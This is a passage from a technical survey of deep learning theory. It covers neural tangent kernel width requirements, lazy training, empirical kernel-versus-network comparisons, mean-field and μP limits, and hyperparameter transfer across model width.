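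Du and colleagues' experiments used 1,000 random inputs, for which n⁶ is 10¹⁸. No computer could have trained a network that wide, but the loss fell in the much narrower networks they trained. As the theory predicts, the weights stayed closer to their initial values and fewer units switched on or off in wider networks.

Later proofs make different assumptions, so their conditions are hard to compare. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, translates several of them to the same setting, a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss and inputs drawn at random from a sphere in d dimensions. Among them are a 2019 result by Song and Yang and one from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*. Without constants and logarithms, the required widths when only the first layer is trained, and their values for n = 50,000 and d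 = 3,072, are:

- Du and colleagues: n⁶, or 1.6 × 10^28 units
- Song and Yang: n⁴/d², or 660 billion units
- Oymak and Soltanolkotabi: n⁴/d³, or 220 million units
- Razborov: the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴, or 70,000 units

This is a large improvement, though real images are not random points on a sphere. A network with 16 units would have about as many weights as there are examples, roughly the minimum needed to fit arbitrary labels. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent may succeed almost down to that minimum, well below the widths at which the kernel stays fixed.

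Early width requirements for deep ReLU networks were even larger. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires a width of order n⁸L¹², where L is the number of hidden layers. For CIFAR-10, n⁸ alone is 4 × 10^37. The previous requirement was larger by a factor of about n¹⁶, so it grew like n²⁴, which is 6 × 10^112 for CIFAR-10. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) showed that a last hidden layer with n units is enough if training starts from suitably chosen weights.

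Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, reduced the condition for deep networks with smooth activation functions to about as many parameters as examples, up to logarithmic factors. In their theorem, the number of weights between the last two hidden layers must grow faster than n · (ln n)⁸. For n = 50,000, (ln n)⁸ is about 190 million, so two hidden layers of equal width would each need about 3 million units to reach n · (ln n)⁸, compared with 224 if we ignore the logarithms. The result is close to optimal as n goes to infinity, but we can learn little from it about networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figure of 70,000 units in the list above also leaves out logarithmic factors.

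Classification is easier than regression because the outputs only need to have the right sign. According to *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (2019), a 2018 analysis by Li and Liang required a width of order ε^(−24) and ε^(−12) examples for a test error of ε. For a 10% error, this is on the order of 10^24 units and a trillion examples. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) reduced the number of examples to order 1/ε² and the width to a power of the logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The analysis relies on the margin by which the limiting kernel separates the two classes. This margin can be used to distinguish true labels from random ones. The result is probably the strongest case for the kernel approach, since it guarantees low test error, not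 just low training error, at a modest width.

Some generalization bounds needed more width than the convergence proofs. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that Cao and Gu's 2019 analysis assumed a width of order n⁷. That is 8 × 10^32 units for CIFAR-10. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020) notes that bounds that depend on the smallest eigenvalue tend to shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

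Razborov thinks there is some truth to the common criticism that this theory is irrelevant to practice, because a network with a fixed kernel learns essentially no useful features. He defends the theory on the grounds that mathematicians usually approach a hard problem by building up tools on toy cases, and that there were few convergence proofs for regression outside this theory. Wang (2026) has since proved, in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The result covers transformers and doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values, but getting close to a stationary point does not by itself guarantee zero training loss.

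### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for any case where a model fits its data while behaving like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They traced this behavior to the scale of the model's output, whereas the work on wide networks had seemed to show that it came from having many units.

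A model with a single weight can be lazy. One example is the model α · h(w), where h(w) = w² − 1. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the target output is 1. The kernel is the squared derivative of the output with respect to w, 4α²w².

- With α = 1, the weight must grow from 1 to 1.414, and the kernel doubles.
- With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the kernel grows by 1%.

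Multiplying the output by a large number means that a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the data, and over such a short distance the derivative hardly changes. Chizat and colleagues prove that essentially any smooth model becomes lazy in this way if its output starts at zero, at least for a fixed length of training. For squared loss, laziness is guaranteed when

(initial error) × (size of second derivative) / (size of first derivative)²

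is much smaller than 1. For the one-weight model, this quantity is 0.5/α.

Large initial weights have the same effect as a large multiplier. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the initial weights by 10 multiplies the output by 100. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks of only 20 units on data generated by a three-unit network. With small initial weights, the units moved until they lined up with those of the three-unit network. With large initial weights, the units hardly moved, but the training loss still came close to zero.

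Width matters because of the multiplier that usually comes with it. For a two-layer network with N units and an output multiplier α(N), Chizat and colleagues show that the quantity above is at most of order

1/√N + 1/(N · α(N))

With the usual α(N) = 1/√N, both terms go to zero and the network becomes lazy. With α(N) = 1/N, the second term stays at 1, and the infinitely wide network can still learn features.

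Some convergence proofs make training lazy directly by changing the scale. Bombari and colleagues duplicate the units of the last hidden layer with opposite output weights, so that the initial output is zero. They also multiply the variance of the output weights by d³n². For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 7 × 10^19, which makes the output weights about 8 billion times as large as usual. The theorem therefore covers networks with few parameters only when their initial weights are far larger than those used in practice.

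Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard initial weights become lazy as all their layers widen. But they argue that the networks that perform well are far from this limit, citing experiments in which their image classifiers became less accurate as α increased.

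## How the kernel limit compares with real networks

Researchers have tested the neural tangent kernel against finite networks on the same images. The kernel often outperforms simple networks but usually does worse than good convolutional networks, by a margin that depends heavily on how those networks are trained.

### Exact kernels on CIFAR-10

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) extended the neural tangent kernel to convolutional networks and found a way to compute it exactly for all of CIFAR-10. They trained the matching finite networks, with 1,024 channels per layer, by stochastic gradient descent on the squared error. For a fair comparison, they left out batch normalization, data augmentation, dropout and weight decay. Some architectures used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the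 last layer. The table gives test accuracies.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel was 10 points more accurate than any earlier fixed kernel on this dataset. Arora and colleagues summarize the remaining gap as 5 to 6 points and conclude that kernel theory can't fully explain the success of neural networks. That summary fits the pooled networks with four or more layers, where the gap is 5 to 7 points, but with three layers the kernel is more accurate than the network. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but didn't improve the kernel's.

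Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, also varied the training method. Their baseline stays close to the theory, with a small constant learning rate and no regularization, and they then added common practices to it. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. These are their CIFAR-10 test accuracies for networks with the 1/√(width) multipliers that kernel theory assumes:

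| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| Network, baseline | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| Average of 64 baseline networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| Network with weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping | 55.4% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| The same network with data augmentation | 69.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
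| Best kernel with augmentation and preprocessing | 62.4% | 73.2% | 84.8% |

The kernel's lead over fully connected networks comes mostly from averaging. A single network's predictions depend partly on its random initial weights. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks removes most of this variation and matches the kernel's performance. For networks with pooling, the average beats the kernel by 8 points, so random initialization can't explain that gap.

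Weight decay and large learning rates both break the equivalence between wide networks and kernels. Together with early stopping, they took the unpooled convolutional network from 6 points worse than its kernel to 11 points better. The infinite-width limit also removes part of the effect of convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, but without pooling, this sharing has no effect on the output of an infinitely wide network. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a wide unpooled network lost accuracy on shifted images as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower one trained with weight decay lost much less.

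The size of the gap depends on preprocessing. ZCA whitening, which reduces the correlations between pixels, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy to 83.2%, compared with 84.9% for the best network given the same preprocessing. Lee and colleagues also found that the Gaussian process kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did slightly better than the neural tangent kernel. This counts against the idea that the tangent kernel captures the benefit of training all the layers.

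### Linearized networks

Another test replaces a finite network with its linear approximation around the initial weights, which behaves exactly like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) ran this test on AlexNet and on LeNet, a small network from the 1990s.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, linearized |
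|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet | Ten kinds of snake from ImageNet | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Ten kinds of snake from ImageNet | 57.0% | 39.2% |

Widening the networks brings the two versions closer, as the theory predicts, but the gap nearly closes only on MNIST. Samarin and colleagues also list results from Chizat and colleagues, who made widened networks lazy by multiplying their output. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of VGG-11, a plain convolutional network, from 89.7% to 61.7%, and the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 91.0% to 56.7%.

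Fixing the features probably reduces accuracy by less than these numbers suggest, because the linearized models often failed to fit even their training data. Linearized LeNet classified only 42.9% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly. It has about 60,000 parameters, but fitting ten outputs for each of 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations. Lee and colleagues had similar trouble with their pooled network, whose linearized version reached a test accuracy of about 70% after more than 10 million steps, whereas the exact kernel reached 77%. The exact kernels are therefore better evidence of how much fixed features reduce accuracy, and the gaps between them and real networks are smaller.

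### How fast the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when networks leave the kernel regime. They first trained a ResNet20 normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (passes through the training data). They then replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, which freezes the kernel, and continued training.

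Switching at the start gives the ordinary neural tangent kernel. Switching after three or four epochs cut the error to at most a third of that kernel's, and switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same accuracy as 200 epochs of normal training. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs. After that it kept changing slowly, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

The theory assumes very small steps as well as very wide layers, so large steps might have caused the mismatch. To check, Fort and colleagues continued normal training after the switching point with an extremely low learning rate. The normal network still beat the linearized one, but only if the switch came in the first few epochs. The evidence shows that the kernel at initialization describes training poorly for networks of this kind. A kernel taken from a partly trained network describes the rest of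 training much better, but current theory doesn't predict what that kernel will be.

In this time, the network may mainly learn which units to activate. A ReLU unit acts as a gate that is open or closed for a given image, so each image activates its own subnetwork. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) took the gates from one network, held them fixed, and used them in a new network whose weights they trained from random values. With gates from early in training, the new network was less accurate than Arora and colleagues' kernel. With gates from late in training, it was more accurate than the kernel and as good as a normally trained network. In the kernel limit, the share of gates that switch during training goes to zero, so an infinitely wide network can't learn which units to activate. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cautiously suggest that this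 explains the 5 to 6 point gap.

### A target with one hidden direction

These experiments leave open whether some better fixed kernel would catch up. For certain artificial problems, theorists have proved that none can. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) gives an example in which the inputs are Gaussian vectors with d independent coordinates. The target depends only on z = ⟨u, x⟩, the input's component along a hidden direction u:

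f(x) = ½ He₂(z) + He_p(z) / √(2 · p!)

He_p is the Hermite polynomial of degree p, so He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The two terms are uncorrelated, and each accounts for half of the target's variance of 1. In this example, d = 100, p = 4, and the number of training examples is n = 100,000.

The kernel's prediction is always a weighted sum of the n functions K(xᵢ, ·), one for each training input. The labels affect only the weights, so the functions contain no information about u. There are about 4.4 million independent polynomials of degree 4 in 100 variables, and if u could be any direction, the degree-4 part of the target is spread almost evenly over them. Sums of 100,000 functions can cover only about 2% of that space. For any kernel chosen without knowing u, the squared error averaged over all directions u is at least 0.46, even if the kernel gets the quadratic part exactly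 right. Kernels that treat all directions alike need on the order of d² examples to learn the quadratic part and d^p, here 100 million, to learn the rest.

A two-layer network can find u and then ignore the other 99 directions:

1. A hidden unit starts with random weights, whose component along u is about 1/√d, or 0.1.
2. Because of the quadratic part of the target, the expected gradient for that unit points along u or −u, with a length proportional to this component.
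3. The actual gradient is an average over n examples, so it also contains random noise with a length of about √(d/n), or 0.03.
4. The signal is about three times the noise, so one large step turns the unit's weights towards u or −u.
5. What remains is to fit a function of the single number z by adjusting the output weights. The number of examples this takes doesn't depend on d.

The signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than about d², which is 10,000 here. In the paper's experiments, networks with 100 and 1,000 hidden units learned the whole target, while the neural tangent kernel learned only the quadratic part.

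This argument depends on the quadratic part because it reveals the direction. Without it, the signal in step 2 would be about (1/√d)³, or 0.001, and the same calculation would give 100 million examples, at least as many as the kernel needs.

*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) proves that if the target depends on a few directions, stochastic gradient descent with weight decay moves the first-layer weights into the space those directions span. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), the target is a single neuron. Gradient descent on one neuron learns it from about d · log d examples, but the error of kernels that treat all directions alike stays above a fixed level when the sample size is any fixed power of d. The comparison favours the network because its form exactly matches the target.

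For deep networks, *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) describes layered targets that a network learns from a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension d, while kernels need more than any polynomial number. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) proves a separation between networks trained by an unmodified form of gradient descent and all inner-product kernels. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU units, and the error it guarantees shrinks only like a power of 1/log log d, and log log d is only 2.6 when d is a million.

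The proved gaps between kernel methods and neural networks are enormous, but the measured ones are mostly modest. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) tries to reconcile these results. One likely reason for the difference is that the theorems use inputs that vary equally in all directions, so the inputs alone give no information about which direction matters for the labels. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and a fixed kernel can do well if the labels depend mainly on the directions with the most variation. The theorems prove that feature learning can hugely reduce the number of examples needed, but they don't establish the size of the reduction on real images.

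### Small datasets and fine-tuning

The kernel view does better when a network has little left to learn. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues note that infinite-width kernels had already performed well on datasets of a few hundred examples. They tested whether a kernel also describes fine-tuning, using the language model RoBERTa-base on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They computed the kernel from the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

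On the sentiment task SST-2, with 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent scored 89.0%. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, the scores were 56.0% and 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel solves 12 of the 14 tasks, meaning that it achieves at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, but in discussing the results they put only ten tasks within 10% at both sample sizes. Eight tasks also met two further tests for kernel behaviour during training. One required the linearized model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so a task could pass even if much of the improvement came from nonlinear learning. They chose the cutoffs by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying data.

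The kernel came much closer to fine-tuning when a prompt made the task resemble pretraining, for example by turning sentiment classification into filling in a blank with "great" or "terrible". With such prompts, it trailed by about 3 points on tasks where it trailed by as much as 16 points without them. Malladi and colleagues prove a matching result for very wide models. If the pretrained model is already nearly right on the new task, fine-tuning changes it so little that the linear approximation holds. They also prove that LoRA updates of high enough rank leave the kernel almost unchanged, which would explain why LoRA can work about as well as full fine-tuning on these tasks.

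This is consistent with Fort and colleagues' results, since in both cases a kernel works well after the network has learned useful features. The experiments support kernel theory as an account of some fine-tuning, but pretraining produced the features that the kernel uses.

### Is the optimizer to blame?

Li and colleagues express the common view that neural networks outperform kernels because they learn features, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Sernau (2024) disputes this in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, arguing that an infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every possible feature, so training could give the useful ones more weight in the output. Sernau proves that adjusting the output weights can reproduce any change to the features. On this account, kernels do badly because they correspond to training with plain stochastic gradient descent, while the best networks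 use optimizers such as Adam.

To test this, Sernau trained six-layer transformers on web text with several versions of their feedforward layers. A finite-width version of the standard kernel did worse than an ordinary layer with frozen features, so in this setting the lack of feature learning can't be the standard kernel's only problem. A kernel based on a modified form of Adam closely matched the frozen layer. The disputed question is whether this kernel can match a layer that learns features, which Sernau leaves to future work.

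The other evidence is against the optimizer as the main explanation. Arora and colleagues trained their finite networks with plain stochastic gradient descent too, and the deeper pooled ones still beat their kernels by 5 to 7 points. Sernau's theorem also covers only what the output weights can express, not how many examples it takes to find them. In the hidden-direction problem, an infinitely wide layer contains features aligned with u, but the learner still needs data to pick them out. With all features frozen, the Adam-style kernel still predicts with a weighted sum of the functions K(xᵢ, ·), so the minimum error of 0.46 applies to it as well. A better optimizer may well improve kernel methods, but they would still need more examples on such problems.

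### Width and depth

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, question the claim that lazy networks learn no features. As the layers get wider, the change in each hidden unit's activation vanishes, but they show that the combined change over all units does not.

The two-layer network from the previous section shows why both descriptions are correct. If it is widened from 10,000 to a million units, each active unit's activation changes by 0.002 instead of 0.02, but the whole activation vector still moves a distance of 1.4. The vector's length grows from about 71 to about 707, so the relative change falls from 2% to 0.2%. The movement is enough to fit the label, but in the limit it doesn't change which inputs the network treats as similar. The dispute is mostly about what to call feature learning, and Jacot and colleagues' theorem that the kernel stays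 fixed is not in doubt.

As an infinitely wide network gets deeper, its kernel gradually stops distinguishing between inputs, and its predictions for new inputs stop depending on the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that ReLU networks avoid this problem if the depth and the stopping time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset. Their analysis assumes that the width is far larger than the depth.

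When that assumption fails, the kernel description can break down even before training. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, computed the kernels of fully connected networks for 200 random initializations at each setting. If the initial weights are large enough for gradients to grow from layer to layer, the kernel varies greatly between initializations, and the ratio of its mean square to its squared mean rises exponentially with depth divided by width. Training also changes the kernel substantially. With smaller initial weights, the kernel is almost the same every time and changes little during training, as the theory predicts. But the gradients then shrink from layer to layer, and the networks quickly become untrainable as they get deeper.

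## Infinite-width limits in which features are learned

The kernel limit is one of several infinite-width limits. A network's parametrization determines which limit it approaches. The parametrization sets how initial weights, output multipliers and learning rates change with width. Infinitely wide networks still learn features under some parametrizations, and one of these has a practical use in training large language models.

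### Dividing by N instead of √N

The earlier example of why the kernel stays fixed was a two-layer ReLU network with N hidden units, output weights of +1 or −1, and one training example whose label is 1 above the initial output. The network's output was a sum over the units divided by √N. If the sum is divided by N instead, each unit has less influence on the output, so the gradient for its weights is smaller. Multiplying the learning rate by N compensates for this, and every active unit then moves at a speed that doesn't depend on the width.

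At the start, a quarter of the units are active with a positive output weight, and another quarter are active with a negative one. Their average activation is 0.8. Training raises the first group's activations and lowers the second group's. By the time the output has risen by 1, the first group's weights have moved by 3.2, which adds 3.2/4 = 0.8 to the output. Nearly all of the second group has become inactive, which adds the remaining 0.2. The kernel, which for this input is the fraction of active units, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

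Apart from random variation, these numbers are the same for ten thousand units as for a million. With the 1/√N multiplier, the weights of the million-unit network changed by only 0.002 and the kernel by 0.0004.

Theorists call this the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with their average effect. The hidden units influence one another only through the output, which is an average over all of them. In the limit, one can therefore track the distribution of the units' weights instead of each unit's weights, and this distribution follows a deterministic equation. Four groups derived this limit in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

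Their results covered networks with one hidden layer and were difficult to extend to deeper networks. Yang and Hu (2020) note in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that several deep versions assumed unusual initial weights. In some, the initial hidden weights are so small that training never changes the function the infinitely wide network computes.

### Features or a kernel, but not both

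Yang and Hu classified the possible limits for fully connected networks of any depth. In their family of parametrizations, each layer has a multiplier N^(−a) and an initial standard deviation N^(−b), where a and b can differ between layers, and the learning rate is proportional to N^(−c). The family includes the kernel and mean-field parametrizations and the standard one, the default in common software.

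Yang and Hu set aside two kinds of parametrization. In an unstable one, the activations or outputs grow without limit as the network gets wider. In a trivial one, the infinitely wide network's function doesn't change in any fixed number of training steps. They proved that for all other parametrizations, the limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. "Learning features" means here that each activation in the last hidden layer changes by an amount that does not vanish as the network gets wider.

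The size of that change explains the result. Suppose each activation changes by about N^(−r). Stability rules out a negative r. If r is positive, the changes vanish in the limit, and the activation function is nearly straight over such short distances. The network then behaves like its linear approximation, which has a fixed kernel. If r is 0, the activations move far enough for the curvature of the activation function to matter, so doubling the learning rate no longer doubles the change in the output, as it would under kernel descent. The kernel parametrization has r = 1/2, and the mean-field one has r = 0.

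The theorem assumes that the network is trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that stays fixed as N grows, and that its activation function is either tanh or a smooth version of ReLU. Some assumption like this is needed because a linear network in which only the first layer is trained does both at once.

Under the standard parametrization, the outputs blow up after a single step unless the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. If it shrinks like 1/N, the limit is a kernel. This is consistent with the feature learning that people observe in ordinary networks, since the theorem only describes the limit as N goes to infinity.

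Another way to bring feature learning into the theory is to keep the kernel limit and correct it for finite width. Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, with Boris Hanin, did this in the book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* by expanding the network's behaviour in powers of depth divided by width, a ratio of 0.01 for 10 layers of 1,000 units. At order zero the kernel is fixed, and the first correction lets it change during training, so feature learning appears as an effect of finite width. The expansion breaks down when depth is comparable to width, which is also where Seleznova and Kutyniok found that kernels vary greatly between initializations. The approach is compatible with the dichotomy because the corrections vanish in the infinite-width limit. In the mean-field limit, by contrast, feature learning is present at order zero.

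### An experiment with word embeddings

Yang and Hu showed how to compute any limit in their family by tracking the distribution of each layer's activations through every training step. This usually takes a lot of computation. With a nonlinear activation function, the amount can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they could track such networks for only a few steps.

A linear network with one hidden layer is much easier, because four numbers describe its limit. Let g and h be independent standard Gaussians. Across the units, the output weights (multiplied by N) have the distribution of Ag + Bh, the input weights have that of Cg + Dh, and the network's output for an input x is (AC + BD)x. Training starts from A = D = 1 and B = C = 0, so the output is 0. Suppose the input is 1, its label is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. One step adds half of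 (C, D) to (A, B) and half of the old (A, B) to (C, D). This changes (A, B) to (1, 0.5) and (C, D) to (0.5, 1), so the output becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, matching the label. The kernel at this input, A² + B² + C² + D², rises from 2 to 2.5.

Yang and Hu used networks of this type to learn word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They trained the networks on two texts from Wikipedia to predict a missing word from the words around it. After training, a network's hidden activations for each word served as that word's embedding. They tested the embeddings on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?", which can be answered by adding and subtracting embeddings.

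| Network | Accuracy, smaller text | Accuracy, larger text |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 256 hidden units | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| 1,024 hidden units | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| Feature-learning limit | 43.31% | 56.45% |

The kernel limit can perform no better than chance on a vocabulary of more than 70,000 words, because its embeddings stay random. The more informative result is that the finite networks' performance rises toward that of the feature-learning limit as they widen.

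They also tested few-shot learning on handwritten characters, where the network sees one example of each of five characters and must recognize new examples of them. The kernel limit of a linear network scored 41.7%, compared with 64.5% for a finite linear network with eight hidden units. The experiments support the feature-learning limit as a description of wide networks on tasks that depend on learned representations, but all the networks were linear with one hidden layer.

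### Tuning a small model for a large one

Many parametrizations give limits in which networks learn features. Yang and Hu singled out the maximal update parametrization (μP), the only one in their family in which every layer changes as much as possible without becoming unstable. For networks with one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field parametrization.

Its practical use comes from hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. Trying out many values on a model with billions of parameters costs too much. If the best values stay the same as the width grows, one can find them on a small model and copy them. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), where they also worked out μP for the Adam optimizer:

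| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or embedding | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/N | 1/N | proportional to 1/N |
| Output | 1/N | 1/N² | proportional to 1/N |

The standard parametrization uses one learning rate for all layers. When a network is made 16 times wider, that rate has to be lowered to keep the hidden layers and outputs stable, but the embeddings then learn too slowly. μP divides the rate by 16 in the hidden and output layers only. In transformers, it also divides the attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors instead of by its square root.

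On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for a standard fully connected network shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, but under μP it did not change. In a translation experiment, Yang, Hu and colleagues used the same amount of computation to tune a 40-million-parameter model directly and to tune a version a quarter as wide, whose settings they then copied to the full model. The median BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with the copied settings. Training diverged when they copied settings without μP.

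The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Its settings came from a search on a model with about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, and the search took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the copied settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and it performed comparably to the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across the evaluation suite.

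That comparison has two flaws that the paper acknowledges. The rerun accidentally used a different type of attention, and the new model trained at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the original precision. Some of the improvement may have come from these differences. The result for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, doesn't have these problems. With settings from a 13-million-parameter model, its test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for well-tuned published settings. The search used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once.

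Dropout and weight decay settings do not carry over, because they control overfitting. Their best values therefore also depend on the amount of data, and μP accounts only for the size of the model. Transfer between models of different depths worked in many of the experiments, but the theory did not cover it.

### Why transfer works, and when it doesn't

*Tensor Programs V* left open why the best learning rate stabilizes at a width where the loss is still improving, which the theory of the limit doesn't explain. The loss must still be improving at that width, because the large model would be unnecessary if the small one were close to it in every respect.

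Soufiane Hayou proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) that, for deep linear networks, the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as the width grows under μP, but not under the standard or kernel parametrizations. Transfer is useful only if the convergence is fast enough.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast transfer must be for tuning a small model to be worthwhile. Near the best learning rate, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so a small error in the rate raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the error. They call transfer fast if this increase shrinks more quickly with width than the gap between the loss and its limit. If the error in the rate and the gap in the loss are both proportional to 1/N, where N is the width, then making the small model ten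 times wider reduces the gap by a factor of 10 and the increase from the copied rate by a factor of 100. They prove that, for a grid search with a large computing budget, tuning a small model beats tuning the large one directly if and only if transfer is fast.

μP doesn't guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to decide whether a random vector in 64 dimensions was longer than the median length. The best learning rate kept drifting as the network widened, and transfer brought no advantage over direct tuning. They suspect that this is because the function is very hard for a two-layer network to approximate, so the networks they trained were still far from the limit.

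To explain why transfer works in some cases, they propose that a few directions in each weight matrix account for most of the fall in the loss. Progress in these directions hardly depends on width and determines the best learning rate. Wider networks make additional progress in the many remaining directions, but this barely shifts the best rate. The pattern appeared in a small transformer trained with Adam, where a learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal up to width 2,048. With a newer optimizer, Muon, progress was spread over more directions and transfer was less reliable. The evidence for this mechanism is qualitative, but the mechanism accounts for both the Adam and Muon results.

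In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out that the derivation of μP makes assumptions that fail in practice. The derivation holds the number of training steps and the dataset fixed as width goes to infinity, whereas real training runs have many more steps than units per layer, and developers usually increase the data along with the model. It also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the activations they act on, but measurements show that they don't.

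To find out why transfer works anyway, Kalra and Barkeshli trained GPT-style models with up to about a billion parameters using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They compared μP with a standard parametrization in which every layer's learning rate shrinks like 1/N. The two differ in four ways, and they tried all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from the embedding layer's learning rate. The standard parametrization transferred about as well as μP when they kept this rate from shrinking with width, and training became unstable when they made it shrink in μP.

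This result makes most of μP look unnecessary for such models, but it supports part of the original theory. *Tensor Programs V* had already explained that lowering the learning rate for the whole network would stop wide models from learning their embeddings. Kalra and Barkeshli used only one dataset and one random seed per configuration.

*Tensor Programs V* argued that μP should be the only parametrization that lets hyperparameters transfer across width, but *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) cites a large 2024 study in which a different parametrization did at least as well. The 2026 paper also reports that the nGPT transformer shows no transfer without a change to its parametrization, and that researchers disagree about transfer across depth.

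Long training runs are another difficulty. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes research indicating that transfer works mainly early in training unless one also adjusts the weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that when the amount of data grew with the model, stronger weight decay made the loss more sensitive to errors in the copied learning rate. Theorists have started with simple cases, such as the linear networks in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), where width and training time increase together.

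### The dispute over a "learning mechanics"

The work on μP led to a prediction about how to scale training settings, which experiments largely confirmed, but to no comparable prediction about generalization. Yang and Hu's equations determine what an infinitely wide network computes after any fixed number of steps, but they hold for random labels as well as true ones. One could use them to compute the network's test error, but this wouldn't explain why the error is low, any more than a held-out test would.

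Some theorists think that this kind of result is nevertheless the right model for the field. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory is emerging and propose to call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with branches of physics. Arthur Jacot, who introduced the neural tangent kernel, is one of the 14 authors. They cite five kinds of evidence:

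- simplified settings that theorists can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks
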